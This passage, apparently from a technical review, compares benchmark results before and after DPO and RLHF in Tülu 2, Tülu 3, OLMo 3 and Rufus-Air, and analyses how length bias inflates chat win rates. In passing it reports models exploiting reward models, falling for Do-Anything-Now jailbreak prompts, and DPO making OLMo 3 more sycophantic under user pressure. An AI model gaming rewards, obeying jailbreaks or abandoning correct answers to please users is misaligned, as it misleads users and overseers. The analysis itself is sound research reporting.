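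Perfect accuracy is less alarming than it sounds, because a pair counts as correct even when its margin is only slightly above zero, and DPO goes on widening the margin after that. Accuracy on fixed pairs is also a poor guide to the answers a model writes itself. DPO's peak learning rate, which sets the size of each update, was a fortieth of the SFT rate, and Lambert thought this low rate was a large part of why DPO had begun to work well.

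Tülu 2 showed a similar pattern. Lambert reports that the 70-billion-parameter model's AlpacaEval win rate rose by 5 points in the first epoch and 4 in the second, and hardly changed in the third. *SimPO* reports that a single epoch generally worked best across the nine preference methods it compares.

### Tülu 2 before and after DPO

Ivison and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 models on 326,154 examples from human and AI-generated sources, then applied Zephyr's DPO recipe. They were surprised that settings chosen for a 7-billion-parameter model also worked for a 70-billion-parameter one. DPO on the larger model took about a week on 512 TPU cores (Google's AI processors).

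| Test | 7B | 13B | 70B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlpacaEval 1 (win rate, %) | 73.9 → 85.1 (+11.2) | 78.9 → 89.5 (+10.6) | 86.6 → 95.1 (+8.5) |
| MT-Bench (1 to 10) | 6.30 → 6.27 | 6.70 → 7.00 | 7.49 → 7.89 |
| MMLU | 50.4 → 50.7 (+0.3) | 55.4 → 55.3 (−0.1) | 67.3 → 67.8 (+0.5) |
| GSM8K | 34.0 → 34.5 (+0.5) | 46.0 → 49.5 (+3.5) | 73.0 → 71.5 (−1.5) |
| Big Bench Hard (difficult reasoning tasks) | 48.5 → 45.5 (−3.0) | 49.5 → 49.4 (−0.1) | 68.4 → 66.0 (−2.4) |
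| Codex-Eval (Python programming) | 36.9 → 40.0 (+3.1) | 49.0 → 48.9 (−0.1) | 68.5 → 68.9 (+0.4) |
| TydiQA (questions in many languages) | 46.4 → 44.5 (−1.9) | 53.2 → 39.7 (−13.5) | 53.6 → 35.8 (−17.8) |
| ToxiGen (% toxic, lower is better) | 7.0 → 0.5 | 1.7 → 1.1 | 0.5 → 0.2 |
| Average, without MT-Bench | 54.7 → 56.3 (+1.6) | 61.5 → 61.6 (+0.1) | 73.8 → 72.1 (−1.7) |
| Mean AlpacaEval answer length (characters) | 1,248 → 1,437 | 1,034 → 1,414 | 1,011 → 1,414 |

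(The paper's average for the 7B model after DPO appears to be a mistake. The individual scores give 57.1, a gain of 2.4.)

Tülu 2's clearest gain from DPO is on AlpacaEval, where the share of comparisons the model failed to win fell by 43% at 7B, 50% at 13B and 63% at 70B. The win rate itself rose least at 70B, where the model had the least room to improve.

Gains on MT-Bench were less consistent, with none at 7B and 0.4 points at 70B. At every size, scores rose for writing, roleplay and the humanities but fell for coding and mathematics. At 13B, writing rose from 7.30 to 8.70 and mathematics fell from 3.75 to 2.95. Each subject has only ten questions with one follow-up each, so a single difference means little, but the direction was the same in all three models.

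Scores on most of the other tests changed too little, or too inconsistently, to support a conclusion. Even the 3.5-point gain on GSM8K at 13B is weak evidence. All the GSM8K scores in the paper are multiples of half a point, which suggests that the evaluation used only 200 questions. If so, the gain amounts to seven more correct answers.

DPO also made Tülu 2's answers longer, by 15% at 7B, 37% at 13B and 40% at 70B. *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* (2024) later replicated this on the 13B model and found an increase of 40 to 45%. GPT-4 tends to favor longer answers when it acts as judge, so some of the AlpacaEval gain may come from length. Tülu 2's answers were still much shorter than Zephyr's, which averaged 2,721 characters.

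GPT-4 rated the answers in UltraFeedback and also judged both chat tests, so DPO trained the models to produce answers that GPT-4 rates highly. Lambert called this a possible form of contamination that is hard to measure. Neither paper includes human ratings, so these results are weaker evidence than InstructGPT's that people would prefer the preference-trained models.

DPO on UltraFeedback produced low toxicity scores only when the starting model was already fairly safe. ToxiGen measures toxicity with prompts designed to draw out hateful statements about particular groups. For Tülu 2 at 7B, SFT reduced toxic responses from 77.3% to 7.0%, and DPO reduced them further to 0.5%. Zephyr had nearly the same DPO stage, yet Ivison and colleagues measured its toxic responses at 64.0%. Lambert connected this result with the filtering of Zephyr's SFT data, which removed replies such as "I do not have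 emotions" and may also have removed refusals. Zephyr also started from a different pretrained model, which could account for part of the gap.

### The fall in multilingual scores

The 70B model's overall average fell because of TydiQA, a test in which the model is given a passage and a question in one of several languages and must find the answer in the passage. Without TydiQA, the average would have risen by about a point.

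Ivison and colleagues attribute the drop to the training data, which is mostly English in both stages. If they are right, DPO moved the models further toward English, and adding multilingual data to both stages might prevent the drop.

The scoring method may also have contributed. TydiQA's F1 score measures how many words an answer shares with a short reference answer, and every extra word lowers it. A model that replies with a full sentence where it used to give a name would lose points even if its multilingual ability hadn't changed. The pattern of losses is consistent with this. The drop was small at 7B, where AlpacaEval answers grew by 15%, and large at 13B and 70B, where they grew by about 40%. But three models are too few to show that longer answers caused the drop, and the paper doesn't give answer lengths for TydiQA. Until someone separates the two causes, a fall of 18 points is not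 good evidence of an equally large loss of multilingual ability.

### TruthfulQA in the training data

Ivison and colleagues left TruthfulQA out of these comparisons because UltraFeedback contained its questions. Cui and colleagues had deliberately included them to test truthfulness. They write that TruthfulQA's reference answers made it easier for GPT-4 to judge honesty, so the preference labels probably reflect those answers. They checked UltraFeedback for overlap with some other prompt sets, including AlpacaEval, but not with TruthfulQA.

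Zephyr's paper reports a TruthfulQA score of 57.4, the highest of the 7B models it compares and well above the 44.9 of Llama 2 Chat 70B. Lambert later reported that UltraFeedback overlaps with TruthfulQA and warned that this probably inflated scores, in the post *UltraFeedback contamination with TruthfulQA* on Hugging Face's public leaderboard. Zephyr's result therefore can't show how truthful the model is on questions it has not seen.

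The gain from DPO may still be partly real. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024), DPO on UltraFeedback raised the 13B Tülu 2 model's TruthfulQA score from 56.6 to 69.3. DPO on the 811 TruthfulQA prompts alone gave 55.7, slightly below the starting score. That run might have been too short to have much effect, since it had only about 25 updates per epoch at the batch size used for the original Tülu 2. Better evidence is that preference data unrelated to the test also raised the score, to 67.4 with comparisons from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites, and to 65.6 with Anthropic's human preference data.

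## What does the preference stage add in later open pipelines, from Tülu 3 to OLMo 3?

In Zephyr and Tülu 2, DPO mainly raised chat scores. In Tülu 3, Lambert and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI also used it to improve specific skills, including mathematics, programming and exact instruction following. They started from Meta's Llama 3.1 models and gathered data for those skills at every stage of training. They used about 270,000 preference pairs for the 8B model and 330,000 for the 70B model, four to five times as many as Zephyr's team.

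### Tülu 3 before and after DPO

| Test | 8B | 70B | 405B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlpacaEval 2 (length-controlled win rate, %) | 12.4 → 33.5 (+21.1) | 26.3 → 49.6 (+23.3) | 30.4 → 49.8 (+19.4) |
| MATH | 31.5 → 42.0 (+10.5) | 53.7 → 62.3 (+8.6) | 63.4 → 59.9 (−3.5) |
| GSM8K | 76.2 → 84.3 (+8.1) | 91.1 → 93.5 (+2.4) | 93.6 → 94.2 (+0.6) |
| IFEval | 72.8 → 81.1 (+8.3) | 82.1 → 82.6 (+0.5) | 82.4 → 85.0 (+2.6) |
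| MMLU | 65.9 → 68.7 (+2.8) | 78.9 → 83.3 (+4.4) | 84.4 → 86.6 (+2.2) |
| PopQA | 29.3 → 29.3 (0.0) | 48.6 → 46.3 (−2.3) | 55.7 → 55.4 (−0.3) |
| TruthfulQA | 46.8 → 56.1 (+9.3) | 55.7 → 67.9 (+12.2) | – |
| Big Bench Hard | 69.7 → 68.7 (−1.0) | 82.6 → 84.8 (+2.2) | 88.0 → 88.8 (+0.8) |
| DROP | 61.3 → 62.5 (+1.2) | 77.2 → 74.1 (−3.1) | – |
| HumanEval (Python programming) | 86.2 → 83.9 (−2.3) | 92.9 → 92.4 (−0.5) | 95.7 → 97.2 (+1.5) |
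| HumanEval+ (the same problems, stricter checks) | 81.4 → 78.6 (−2.8) | 87.3 → 88.4 (+1.1) | 93.3 → 93.9 (+0.6) |
| Safety (average of six tests) | 93.1 → 87.2 (−5.9) | 94.4 → 89.0 (−5.4) | 87.7 → 85.5 (−2.2) |
| Average | 60.6 → 64.7 (+4.1) | 72.6 → 76.2 (+3.6) | 77.5 → 79.6 (+2.1) |

(The team prompted the 405B model differently on some tests, so its scores are not strictly comparable with those of the smaller models.)

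Chat scores again rose the most. The AlpacaEval 2 win rate increased by 19 to 23 points at every size, and the two larger models matched GPT-4 Turbo, the baseline model in that test.

DPO had brought no consistent gain in mathematics in Tülu 2, but in Tülu 3, GSM8K scores rose at all three model sizes, and MATH scores rose by about 10 points in the two smaller models. The 405B model's MATH score fell by 3.5 points. Training that model took 256 GPUs at a time, and Lambert and colleagues had little budget for tuning its settings, so poor tuning is one possible explanation for the drop.

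IFEval scores also rose at every size, but only the 8B model gained much. Its SFT checkpoint scored about 9 points below the 70B model's, and most of that gap was gone after DPO. The gain may be due to new data as easily as to DPO, because the preference stage added prompts with the kinds of constraints IFEval checks.

Knowledge scores moved less. MMLU rose by 2 to 4 points, while PopQA stayed level or fell.

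The gains of 9 and 12 points on TruthfulQA are more credible than Zephyr's high score, because Lambert and colleagues used a version of UltraFeedback without TruthfulQA questions. They also searched their other training data for overlap with their tests.

The remaining rows show no clear pattern. The 8B model's 2.3-point loss on HumanEval amounts to about four problems, because the benchmark has only 164. Big Bench Hard is even harder to interpret because the paper contains two sets of scores for it. DPO raised the 70B model's score by 2.2 points in the table above but lowered it by 0.9 in the other set.

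### How much of the average gain could be chance?

The spread between SFT runs with different random seeds gives a yardstick for luck. At 8B, the averages of five runs differed by only 0.3 points, so luck in the SFT run cannot explain a gain of 4.1. (The paper scores its chosen 8B checkpoint at 60.1 in that comparison and 60.6 in the summary above, mostly because of different MMLU scores.)

At 70B, three SFT runs differed by 2.6 points, and DPO's gain of 3.6 is not much larger. The team started DPO from the best of the three, which probably raises the SFT score a little and makes DPO's gain look smaller. However, they don't report repeating the final DPO run with other seeds, and they chose its data partly based on results from these same tests.

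The average also depends heavily on AlpacaEval. Without it, the gain shrinks to 2.6 points at 8B, 1.8 at 70B and 0.3 at 405B. At 405B, the preference stage improved chat a lot but barely changed the average of the other tests, because small gains in knowledge, programming and instruction following roughly offset the losses on MATH and safety.

The other changes at 70B can still be meaningful. MMLU has thousands of questions, so a 4.4-point gain on it is hard to attribute to luck in answering them. But we can't tell from a single run how much of such a gain another run would reproduce.

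### Tests the team had set aside

Lambert and colleagues scored the SFT and DPO checkpoints on two tests for each of five skills. One was a development test, and the other came from a separate group of tests whose results they had not looked at while developing the models. The table gives the change from SFT to DPO in points, using the second set of Big Bench Hard scores.

| Skill | Development test | 8B | 70B | Unseen test | 8B | 70B |
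| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Knowledge | MMLU | +2.8 | +4.4 | GPQA (expert-level science) | −0.7 | +4.7 |
| Reasoning | Big Bench Hard | −2.1 | −0.9 | AGIEval (admission and similar exams) | +5.6 | +1.8 |
| Mathematics | MATH | +10.5 | +8.6 | DeepMind Mathematics | +0.7 | −0.3 |
| Programming | HumanEval | −2.3 | −0.5 | BigCodeBench-Hard | −2.0 | +10.8 |
| Instruction following | IFEval | +8.3 | +0.5 | IFEval-OOD (new kinds of constraint) | +6.3 | −0.4 |

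The average score on the unseen benchmarks also rose, from 29.9 to 31.9 at 8B and from 41.0 to 44.4 at 70B. Much of the 70B gain comes from BigCodeBench-Hard, which has only 148 problems. The 10.8-point gain there amounts to 16 problems, and without the benchmark, the average gain falls to about 1.5 points.

The gain in mathematics did not carry over to the unseen test, DeepMind Mathematics, at either model size. Lambert and colleagues concluded that they had overfitted to MATH to some extent, and suspected that formatting was part of the problem. MATH often calls for answers in LaTeX, a typesetting system for formulas, and the trained models tended to use LaTeX on DeepMind Mathematics too, although the questions didn't ask for it. This interfered with the models' reasoning and caused the scoring program to miss some answers, so the models may have improved at mathematics by more than the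 unseen test measured. Even so, the gain is much less useful than it appears on MATH if it disappears when the answer format changes.

The 8B model did better on instruction following. It kept most of its gain on IFEval-OOD, which uses 52 constraints that are not in IFEval, such as putting an emoji at the end of every sentence. But all the IFEval-OOD scores were low. After DPO, the 8B model met the constraints in only 24% of prompts, compared with 81% on IFEval.

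The largest gain, in chat, has no such check. The unseen set includes a chat test, HREF, in which a judge compares a model's answers with those of Llama 3.1 405B Instruct, usually with a human-written answer for reference. But the paper reports HREF scores only for the finished models. Tülu 3 70B scored higher than Llama 3.1 70B Instruct on AlpacaEval 2 (49.8% to 33.4%) but lower on HREF (42.3% to 45.6%). The 8B models show the same reversal. HREF may favor Llama, since both the comparison model and the main judge are Llama models. Even so, the reversal is a reason to doubt that a 20-point gain on AlpacaEval would mean a 20-point gain on another chat test.

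### The drop in safety scores

DPO lowered Tülu 3's average safety score at all three model sizes. That average covers six tests, each of which uses a classifier called WildGuard to judge whether the model refused. A test's score is the share of prompts on which the model correctly refused or complied.

| Test | 8B | 70B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| HarmBench (harmful requests) | 98.4 → 94.4 | 98.8 → 97.8 |
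| WildGuardTest (plain and disguised requests) | 99.2 → 98.9 | 99.1 → 99.2 |
| WildJailbreak (disguised requests, some of them harmless) | 86.7 → 81.1 | 88.6 → 86.3 |
| JailbreakTrigger (13 methods of attack) | 95.8 → 87.0 | 95.3 → 87.0 |
| Do-Anything-Now (HarmBench requests inside jailbreak prompts) | 88.3 → 69.7 | 93.7 → 69.0 |
| XSTest (unsafe prompts and harmless ones that resemble them) | 90.4 → 92.4 | 91.1 → 94.9 |

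A jailbreak is a prompt designed to bypass a model's restrictions. Most of the drop comes from the two tests built around known jailbreaks, especially Do-Anything-Now. Of that test's 300 prompts, the 8B model failed to refuse about 56 more after DPO than before, and the 70B model about 74 more.

Do-Anything-Now takes harmful requests from HarmBench and adds a jailbreak text, a long set of instructions telling the model to ignore its rules. At 70B, DPO lowered the refusal rate by 1 point on requests without the jailbreak text and by almost 25 points on requests with it. In InstructGPT (2022), PPO similarly made the model's text more toxic only when the prompt asked for toxic text.

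XSTest scores improved at both model sizes. More than half of the test's prompts are harmless, and refusing those counts as an error. The models refused less on most of the other tests, so the improvement probably came from refusing fewer harmless requests.

The preference labels may be part of the cause. GPT-4o rated each answer in the new data for the same four qualities as in UltraFeedback, which do not include safety, so an answer that complies with a disguised harmful request can score higher than a refusal. Lambert and colleagues did not test this explanation, which they could have done by adding a safety rating and repeating the run.

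DPO lowered the 8B model's safety score by 5.9 points, a moderate loss compared with what SFT had added. Removing the safety data from SFT lowered the score about three times as much, from 93.1 to 74.7. The DPO model also still scored 12 points above Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The scores may overstate the danger, because they measure whether a model refused, not whether its answer would help anyone do harm. A model that goes along with a jailbreak but gives only vague advice still fails. The team had no unseen safety test, so these six tests are the only evidence on how Tülu 3's safety changed.

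### OLMo 3 before and after DPO

Tülu 3's recipe became the institute's standard. In *2 OLMo 2 Furious*, Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues (2025) adapted it for OLMo 2, a family of models with 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters. They kept the order of SFT, DPO and RLVR, chose data with more permissive licenses and extended the RLVR stage.

OLMo 3, from late 2025, uses the middle stage for a different purpose. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) treats preference optimization mainly as a way to make a model more capable than imitation can, rather than to match people's tastes. All the preference pairs for the Think models, and about half of those for the Instruct models, contrast an answer from a strong model with one from a much weaker model, an approach called delta learning.

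The Instruct models answer directly, while the Think models first write a long chain of reasoning, which doesn't count toward the score. The last column below measures noise. Ettinger and colleagues ran the tests three times on each of 14 models and averaged the models' standard deviations.

| Test | Instruct 7B | Instruct 32B | Think 7B | Think 32B | Deviation between runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
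| AlpacaEval 2 (length-controlled, %) | 21.8 → 43.3 | 42.2 → 69.7 | 43.9 → 50.6 | 69.1 → 78.6 | 1.2 |
| MATH | 65.1 → 79.6 | 74.4 → 86.6 | 94.4 → 92.4 | 95.6 → 95.9 | 0.3 |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 6.7 → 23.5 | 12.7 → 35.2 | 69.6 → 74.6 | 73.5 → 76.0 | 0.5 |
| AIME 2025 | 7.2 → 20.4 | 8.2 → 23.3 | 57.6 → 62.7 | 66.2 → 70.7 | – |
| OMEGA (mathematics) | 14.4 → 22.8 | 15.5 → 33.3 | 37.8 → 40.5 | 43.1 → 45.2 | 0.6 |
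| Big Bench Hard | 51.0 → 69.3 | 69.0 → 82.1 | 84.1 → 83.7 | 88.8 → 89.1 | 0.4 |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | 18.0 → 28.4 | 30.6 → 51.1 | 57.9 → 60.6 | 70.5 → 74.5 | 0.6 |
| AGIEval | 59.2 → 64.0 | 71.7 → 79.4 | 77.2 → 79.1 | 85.9 → 87.8 | 0.4 |
| HumanEval+ | 69.8 → 72.9 | 80.8 → 85.7 | 88.2 → 91.4 | 90.0 → 91.6 | 0.5 |
| MBPP+ (short Python problems) | 56.5 → 55.9 | 61.5 → 63.6 | 63.2 → 63.0 | 66.7 → 67.2 | 0.3 |
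| LiveCodeBench (competitive programming) | 20.0 → 18.8 | 35.4 → 49.6 | 67.8 → 75.1 | 75.8 → 81.9 | 0.3 |
| IFEval | 81.7 → 82.0 | 87.7 → 87.3 | 77.9 → 75.9 | 83.9 → 80.6 | 0.9 |
| IFBench (less familiar constraints) | 27.4 → 29.3 | 29.7 → 36.3 | 30.0 → 28.3 | 37.0 → 34.4 | – |
| MMLU | 67.1 → 69.1 | 79.0 → 81.9 | 74.9 → 74.8 | 85.3 → 85.2 | 0.2 |
| PopQA | 16.5 → 20.7 | 23.7 → 28.5 | 20.8 → 24.7 | 33.1 → 37.0 | 0.2 |
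| GPQA | 30.0 → 37.9 | 41.3 → 47.9 | 45.8 → 48.6 | 55.7 → 57.6 | 1.5 |
| Safety | 89.5 → 89.9 | 92.1 → 88.9 | 65.8 → 67.7 | 64.8 → 65.3 | – |

The Instruct models improved far more than Tülu 3 had, and on many more tests. Across the fifteen tests other than AlpacaEval and safety, the average gain was 6.9 points at 7B and 10.0 at 32B. Large gains were no longer limited to chat, as the 32B model gained about as much on AIME 2024 and ZebraLogic as Tülu 3's models had gained on AlpacaEval. DPO also helped when the models could use a search tool, raising the score on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, from 74.2 to 79.8 at 7B and from 82.3 to 85.3 at 32B.

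On the same average, the Think models gained 1.9 points at 7B and 1.6 at 32B. They had less room to improve on some tests, such as MATH, where they already scored about 95 after SFT alone. They gained more on harder problems, including 6 to 7 points on LiveCodeBench and 2.5 to 5 on AIME.

AIME has only 30 problems a year. The deviation between runs is small because each model attempts every problem 32 times, and it does not measure how the model would do on different problems. But DPO raised the score for both years in all four models, so the gains are unlikely to be due to the particular questions.

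The deviations also exclude random variation between training runs. Ettinger and colleagues tried several learning rates and dataset sizes for DPO and used these tests to pick the best checkpoints, which somewhat favors the DPO scores. They selected the SFT checkpoints in a similar way. The Instruct models' gains of 10 or 20 points are too large for this to matter much, but the Think models' gains of 2 points are less certain.

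Exact instruction following did not improve as it had in Tülu 3 8B. IFEval scores hardly changed in the Instruct models and fell in both Think models, as did IFBench scores. In the Think models, exact instruction following improved only in the final RLVR stage, although the paper's text describes it as improving from stage to stage. The size of the 32B Think model's drop on IFEval is uncertain, because one table in the paper gives it as 3.3 points and another as 1.4.

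PopQA rose by about 4 points in all four models, whereas it stayed level or fell in Tülu 3. MMLU rose by 2 to 3 points in the Instruct models and did not change in the Think models. DPO's effect on knowledge scores differs between pipelines and between models from the same pipeline.

The safety drop recurred in only one of the four models, Instruct 32B, which lost 3.2 points. The other three stayed level or gained slightly. A preference stage does not have to lower a model's safety scores, although the Think models scored only about 65 after SFT, which left much less room for a drop.

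Test suites like this one can also miss side effects. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* reports that DPO made OLMo 3 7B more likely to give up a correct answer under user pressure, raising the rate from 12% to 32%. Tülu 3 8B's rate fell slightly at the same stage.

### What was left after the final stage

Both Tülu 3 and OLMo 3 follow DPO with RLVR, which also trains for mathematics and instruction following, so RLVR might have produced the same gains without DPO. Ettinger and colleagues tested this on the 7B Think model by running 1,000 steps of RLVR from the SFT checkpoint and 1,000 from the DPO checkpoint.

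| Training | Average of ten tests | IFEval | AIME 2025 | GPQA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SFT | 70.1 | 77.9 | 57.6 | 45.8 |
| SFT, then DPO | 72.7 | 75.9 | 62.7 | 48.6 |
| SFT, then RLVR | 71.9 | 82.8 | 62.4 | 42.7 |
| SFT, then DPO, then RLVR | 74.1 | 82.3 | 64.2 | 50.2 |

The model with DPO scored an average of 2.6 points higher than the one without it before RLVR and 2.2 points higher after RLVR, but the differences on individual tests changed. On AIME 2025, RLVR alone nearly matched DPO alone, and DPO's advantage shrank from 5 points to 2 after RLVR. Its loss on IFEval nearly disappeared. A third of the remaining 2.2-point advantage comes from GPQA, the noisiest of the tests, and the team evaluated each model only once for this comparison.

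The larger models kept less of their chat gain after RLVR. RLVR lowered the Instruct 32B model's AlpacaEval score from 69.7 to 59.8, still well above the 42.2 it had after SFT. It lowered the Think 32B model's score from 78.6 to 74.2, and then to 69.1 when the team extended RLVR from 750 steps to 2,300. The Think model had also scored 69.1 before DPO, so comparing only the SFT checkpoint with the finished model would hide the chat gain from the preference stage.

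Ettinger and colleagues also repeated the Zephyr team's control, further SFT on the chosen answers, on a development version of the 7B Think model. This lowered the model's average score from 70.3 to 64.5, while DPO on the same answers, paired with the weaker ones, raised it to 72.9. At least in that model, the gain from DPO did not come simply from training on more good answers.

### Preference training as the last of eight stages

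Amazon's *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, September 2026) moves preference training to the end. The team started from GLM-4.5-Air-Base, an open model with 106 billion parameters, 12 billion of them active for each token. After SFT on 9 million examples, they ran reinforcement learning for reasoning, then for programming, then for instruction following. Three more stages trained the model to use tools, write software and search the web. The final stage was RLHF, with a reward model scoring the answers.

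They chose the order mainly by how easily training could exploit each reward. A program that checks a mathematical answer is hard to exploit, but a model trained against a reward model may learn to produce answers that score well without being better. Putting RLHF last limits how much of the training has this problem.

This stage improved open-ended answers and barely changed most other scores. On Arena-Hard v2, where a language model compares answers with those of an early version of GPT-4, the win rate rose from 83.1% to 89.1% on difficult prompts and from 38.6% to 53.0% on creative writing. IFBench rose from 80.0 to 80.7, AIME 2025 stayed at 90.0, and AIME 2024 fell from 85.0 to 83.75, a drop equivalent to less than one problem.

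Scores on two of the three search tests barely changed either. The score on the third, Seal-0, whose questions turn up conflicting or unhelpful search results, fell from 54.0 to 51.4. RLHF was the only stage between the two measurements, so it may have caused the drop, but a difference that small could also be noise.

Even after its 14-point gain, Rufus-Air trailed the official GLM-4.5-Air, which started from the same base model and won 60.3% of the creative writing comparisons. Chang and colleagues did not try a reward model tuned for style. They also did not report Arena-Hard scores for the stages before web search, so it is unclear whether SFT had left the model weak at creative writing or the long run of reinforcement learning had made it worse. If the earlier reinforcement learning had made it worse, part of the gain from the final RLHF stage was a recovery of lost ability.

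Another reason for the narrow effect is that RLHF came after stages that had already trained the model on mathematics, programming and instruction following, using rewards designed for those skills. Tülu 3 and OLMo 3 instead applied DPO straight after SFT, when there was more left to gain.

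## How much of the gain in chat win rate is length and style?

Length explains much of the gain in some early experiments and less of it in recent pipelines. In 2023, PPO with a reward for length alone beat the SFT model about as often as PPO with a learned reward model did. More recently, DPO raised the length-corrected win rates of Tülu 3 and OLMo 3's Instruct models by 19 to 28 points. That correction does not account for formatting and tone, which are harder to separate from quality.

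### Why preference training makes answers longer

Judges tend to prefer longer answers, so the chosen answers in preference data tend to be longer. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), people rated answers from several models. After adjustment for the prompt, the model and the answer's position, an answer one standard deviation longer scored 5.56 points higher. Lists and headings were associated with scores 1.93 points higher, and refusals or disclaimers with scores 2.14 points lower. Language models show a similar tendency when they act as judges. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four models compared summaries of news articles, and the longer summary won about 74% of the decided comparisons, although the summaries differed by only 13 or 14 words on average.

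Even a small length gap between chosen and rejected answers in the data can make a model's answers much longer. Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, trained the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on two sets of human comparisons. In Anthropic's dialogue data, chosen answers averaged 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7. In a set of Reddit summaries, the averages were 37.9 and 35.2. After DPO, the models wrote answers about twice as long as those in the data.

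DPO uses $\beta$ times an answer's log-ratio as an implicit reward. This reward had little or no correlation with length on answers from the dataset. On the trained models' own answers, which were often much longer, length explained 30 to 46% of the variation in reward. The models had extrapolated a weak preference for length far beyond the lengths in the data.

The DPO loss may add to the length bias because it sums the log-ratios of all the tokens in an answer. If the chosen answer has 400 tokens and the rejected one has 200, an update that raises the log-probability of every token in both by 0.01 increases the margin by 0.1 × (4 − 2) = 0.2 when $\beta = 0.1$. The loss falls even though the update changed the log-probability of every token equally.

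The length-normalized DPO used for Tülu 3 avoids this by averaging over the $|y|$ tokens of each answer:

$$m_{\text{norm}} = \beta\left(\frac{\log \rho_\theta(x,y^+)}{|y^+|} - \frac{\log \rho_\theta(x,y^-)}{|y^-|}\right)$$

Here $\rho_\theta(x,y)$ is an answer's probability under the model in training divided by its probability under the reference model. The loss is still $-\log\sigma(m_{\text{norm}})$. In the example, both averages are 0.01, so the margin doesn't change. *Limite 1B* uses this version with Tülu 3's $\beta$ of 5, and *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the same settings for OLMo 2.

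Another modified loss, from *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), produced answers 10 to 40% shorter than existing methods did while improving performance. This supports the view that the standard loss causes some of the extra length. But changing the loss does not change which answers the judge chose, so if those are usually the longer ones, a model can still learn to write longer answers.

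Tülu 3's preference data had less of this problem. Its chosen answers averaged 443.9 tokens and its rejected answers 441.3, according to *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025). Because these lengths are nearly equal and Tülu 3 used a length-normalized loss, length is unlikely to explain most of its chat gain.

### PPO with length as the only reward

The most direct test of length's role comes from Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*. They ran PPO on 7-billion-parameter Llama models in three settings: answers to general questions (WebGPT), answers to technical questions from Stack Exchange, and dialogues with machine-made preference labels (RLCD). They then repeated PPO without a reward model, using only the reward

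$$R(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{|y|}{L} - 1\right|$$

which is highest when the answer has exactly $L$ tokens. They set $L$ to 156, 250 and 120 in the three settings, always above the SFT model's average length. A third method involved no further training: sample eight answers from the SFT model and keep the longest.

The table shows win rates against ordinary SFT answers, with mean lengths in tokens in parentheses. A set of 12 simulated annotators built on OpenAI models judged pairs of answers to 500 prompts in each setting.

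| Method | WebGPT | Stack Exchange | RLCD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SFT | 50% (100) | 50% (203) | 50% (59) |
| PPO with a learned reward model | 58% (230) | 58% (257) | 63% (94) |
| PPO with the length reward | 56% (118) | 59% (252) | 64% (98) |
| PPO with the length reward and no KL penalty | 53% (167) | 58% (248) | 51% (163) |
| Longest of eight SFT answers | 48% (141) | 57% (249) | 52% (117) |

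With 500 prompts, differences of one or two points between the two main versions of PPO are too small to tell us much. In these settings, a reward model trained on tens of thousands of comparisons had no clear advantage over a reward based only on token count.

The judge may have responded to more than length, even though the reward measured only length. On WebGPT, PPO with the length reward produced answers only 18 tokens longer than the SFT model's and won 56% of comparisons. Choosing the longest of eight SFT answers produced even longer answers but won only 48%. Removing the KL penalty also made answers longer but lowered the win rate on WebGPT and RLCD. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty discourages repetitive padding, so the model has to reach the target length with more descriptive answers. If so, some of the gain from the length reward came from better content.

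They also measured how much of the learned reward's increase came from length, by grouping answers into bands 20 tokens wide and comparing the SFT and PPO models' scores within each band. Within bands, only 2% of the increase remained on WebGPT, 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack Exchange. The WebGPT figure is uncertain because the two models' answers had few lengths in common, but a run with a stronger KL penalty, which kept the lengths closer, still gave only 15%. These percentages are shares of the increase in the reward model's scores, not of the win rate.

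Balancing the preference data by length had different effects in the three settings. On WebGPT, it cut the reward model's accuracy from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely above chance, so length had accounted for most of the model's above-chance accuracy. On Stack Exchange, accuracy fell from 70% to 61.9%, but PPO with the new reward model produced answers that beat those from standard PPO 57% of the time. These answers were only 148 tokens long, shorter than the SFT model's, so PPO can improve answers without lengthening them if the reward model can learn from something other than length. On RLCD, PPO with the new reward model won only 44% of comparisons with standard PPO.

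These models and datasets are small and old by current standards. The experiments are good evidence that length can account for most of a preference stage's gain in win rate, but not that it does in most preference stages.

### Limiting length in DPO

Park and colleagues added a length term to the DPO margin:

$$m_{\text{reg}} = m + \alpha\big(|y^+| - |y^-|\big)$$

When the chosen answer is longer, the added term makes the margin larger and the loss smaller from the start, so the pair has less influence on training. With $\alpha = 0.01$ and a chosen answer 100 tokens longer than the rejected one, the term lowers the initial weight of the update from 0.5 to 0.27. If the chosen answer is 100 tokens shorter, the term raises the weight to 0.73.

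The new length term made answers much shorter without significantly changing their win rates, even though the judge, GPT-4, tends to prefer long answers. A high $\beta$ also keeps answers short, so Park and colleagues used it to compare models at equal length. Models with the length term and a low $\beta$ matched the length of standard DPO models with a $\beta$ of 0.5, but had win rates close to 20% higher on dialogue and 15% higher on summaries. The difference must come from something other than length, such as clearer or more relevant answers.

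Without the length term, the model also stopped improving sooner. On the dialogue data, standard DPO made answers nearly twice as long as the SFT model's within the first tenth of an epoch, and its win rate peaked at that point. The version with the length term improved throughout two epochs and finished with a higher win rate and answers almost half as long.

*BA-DPO* (2026) found that this remedy can overcorrect. It tested the remedy on MultiPref, a dataset of human preference labels, using models with 0.5 and 8 billion parameters. The penalty removed 77 to 89% of the length that DPO had added, but the models then preferred the shorter of two answers. People sometimes choose a longer answer because it is better, and a fixed penalty counts against those answers too.

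### How length-controlled AlpacaEval works

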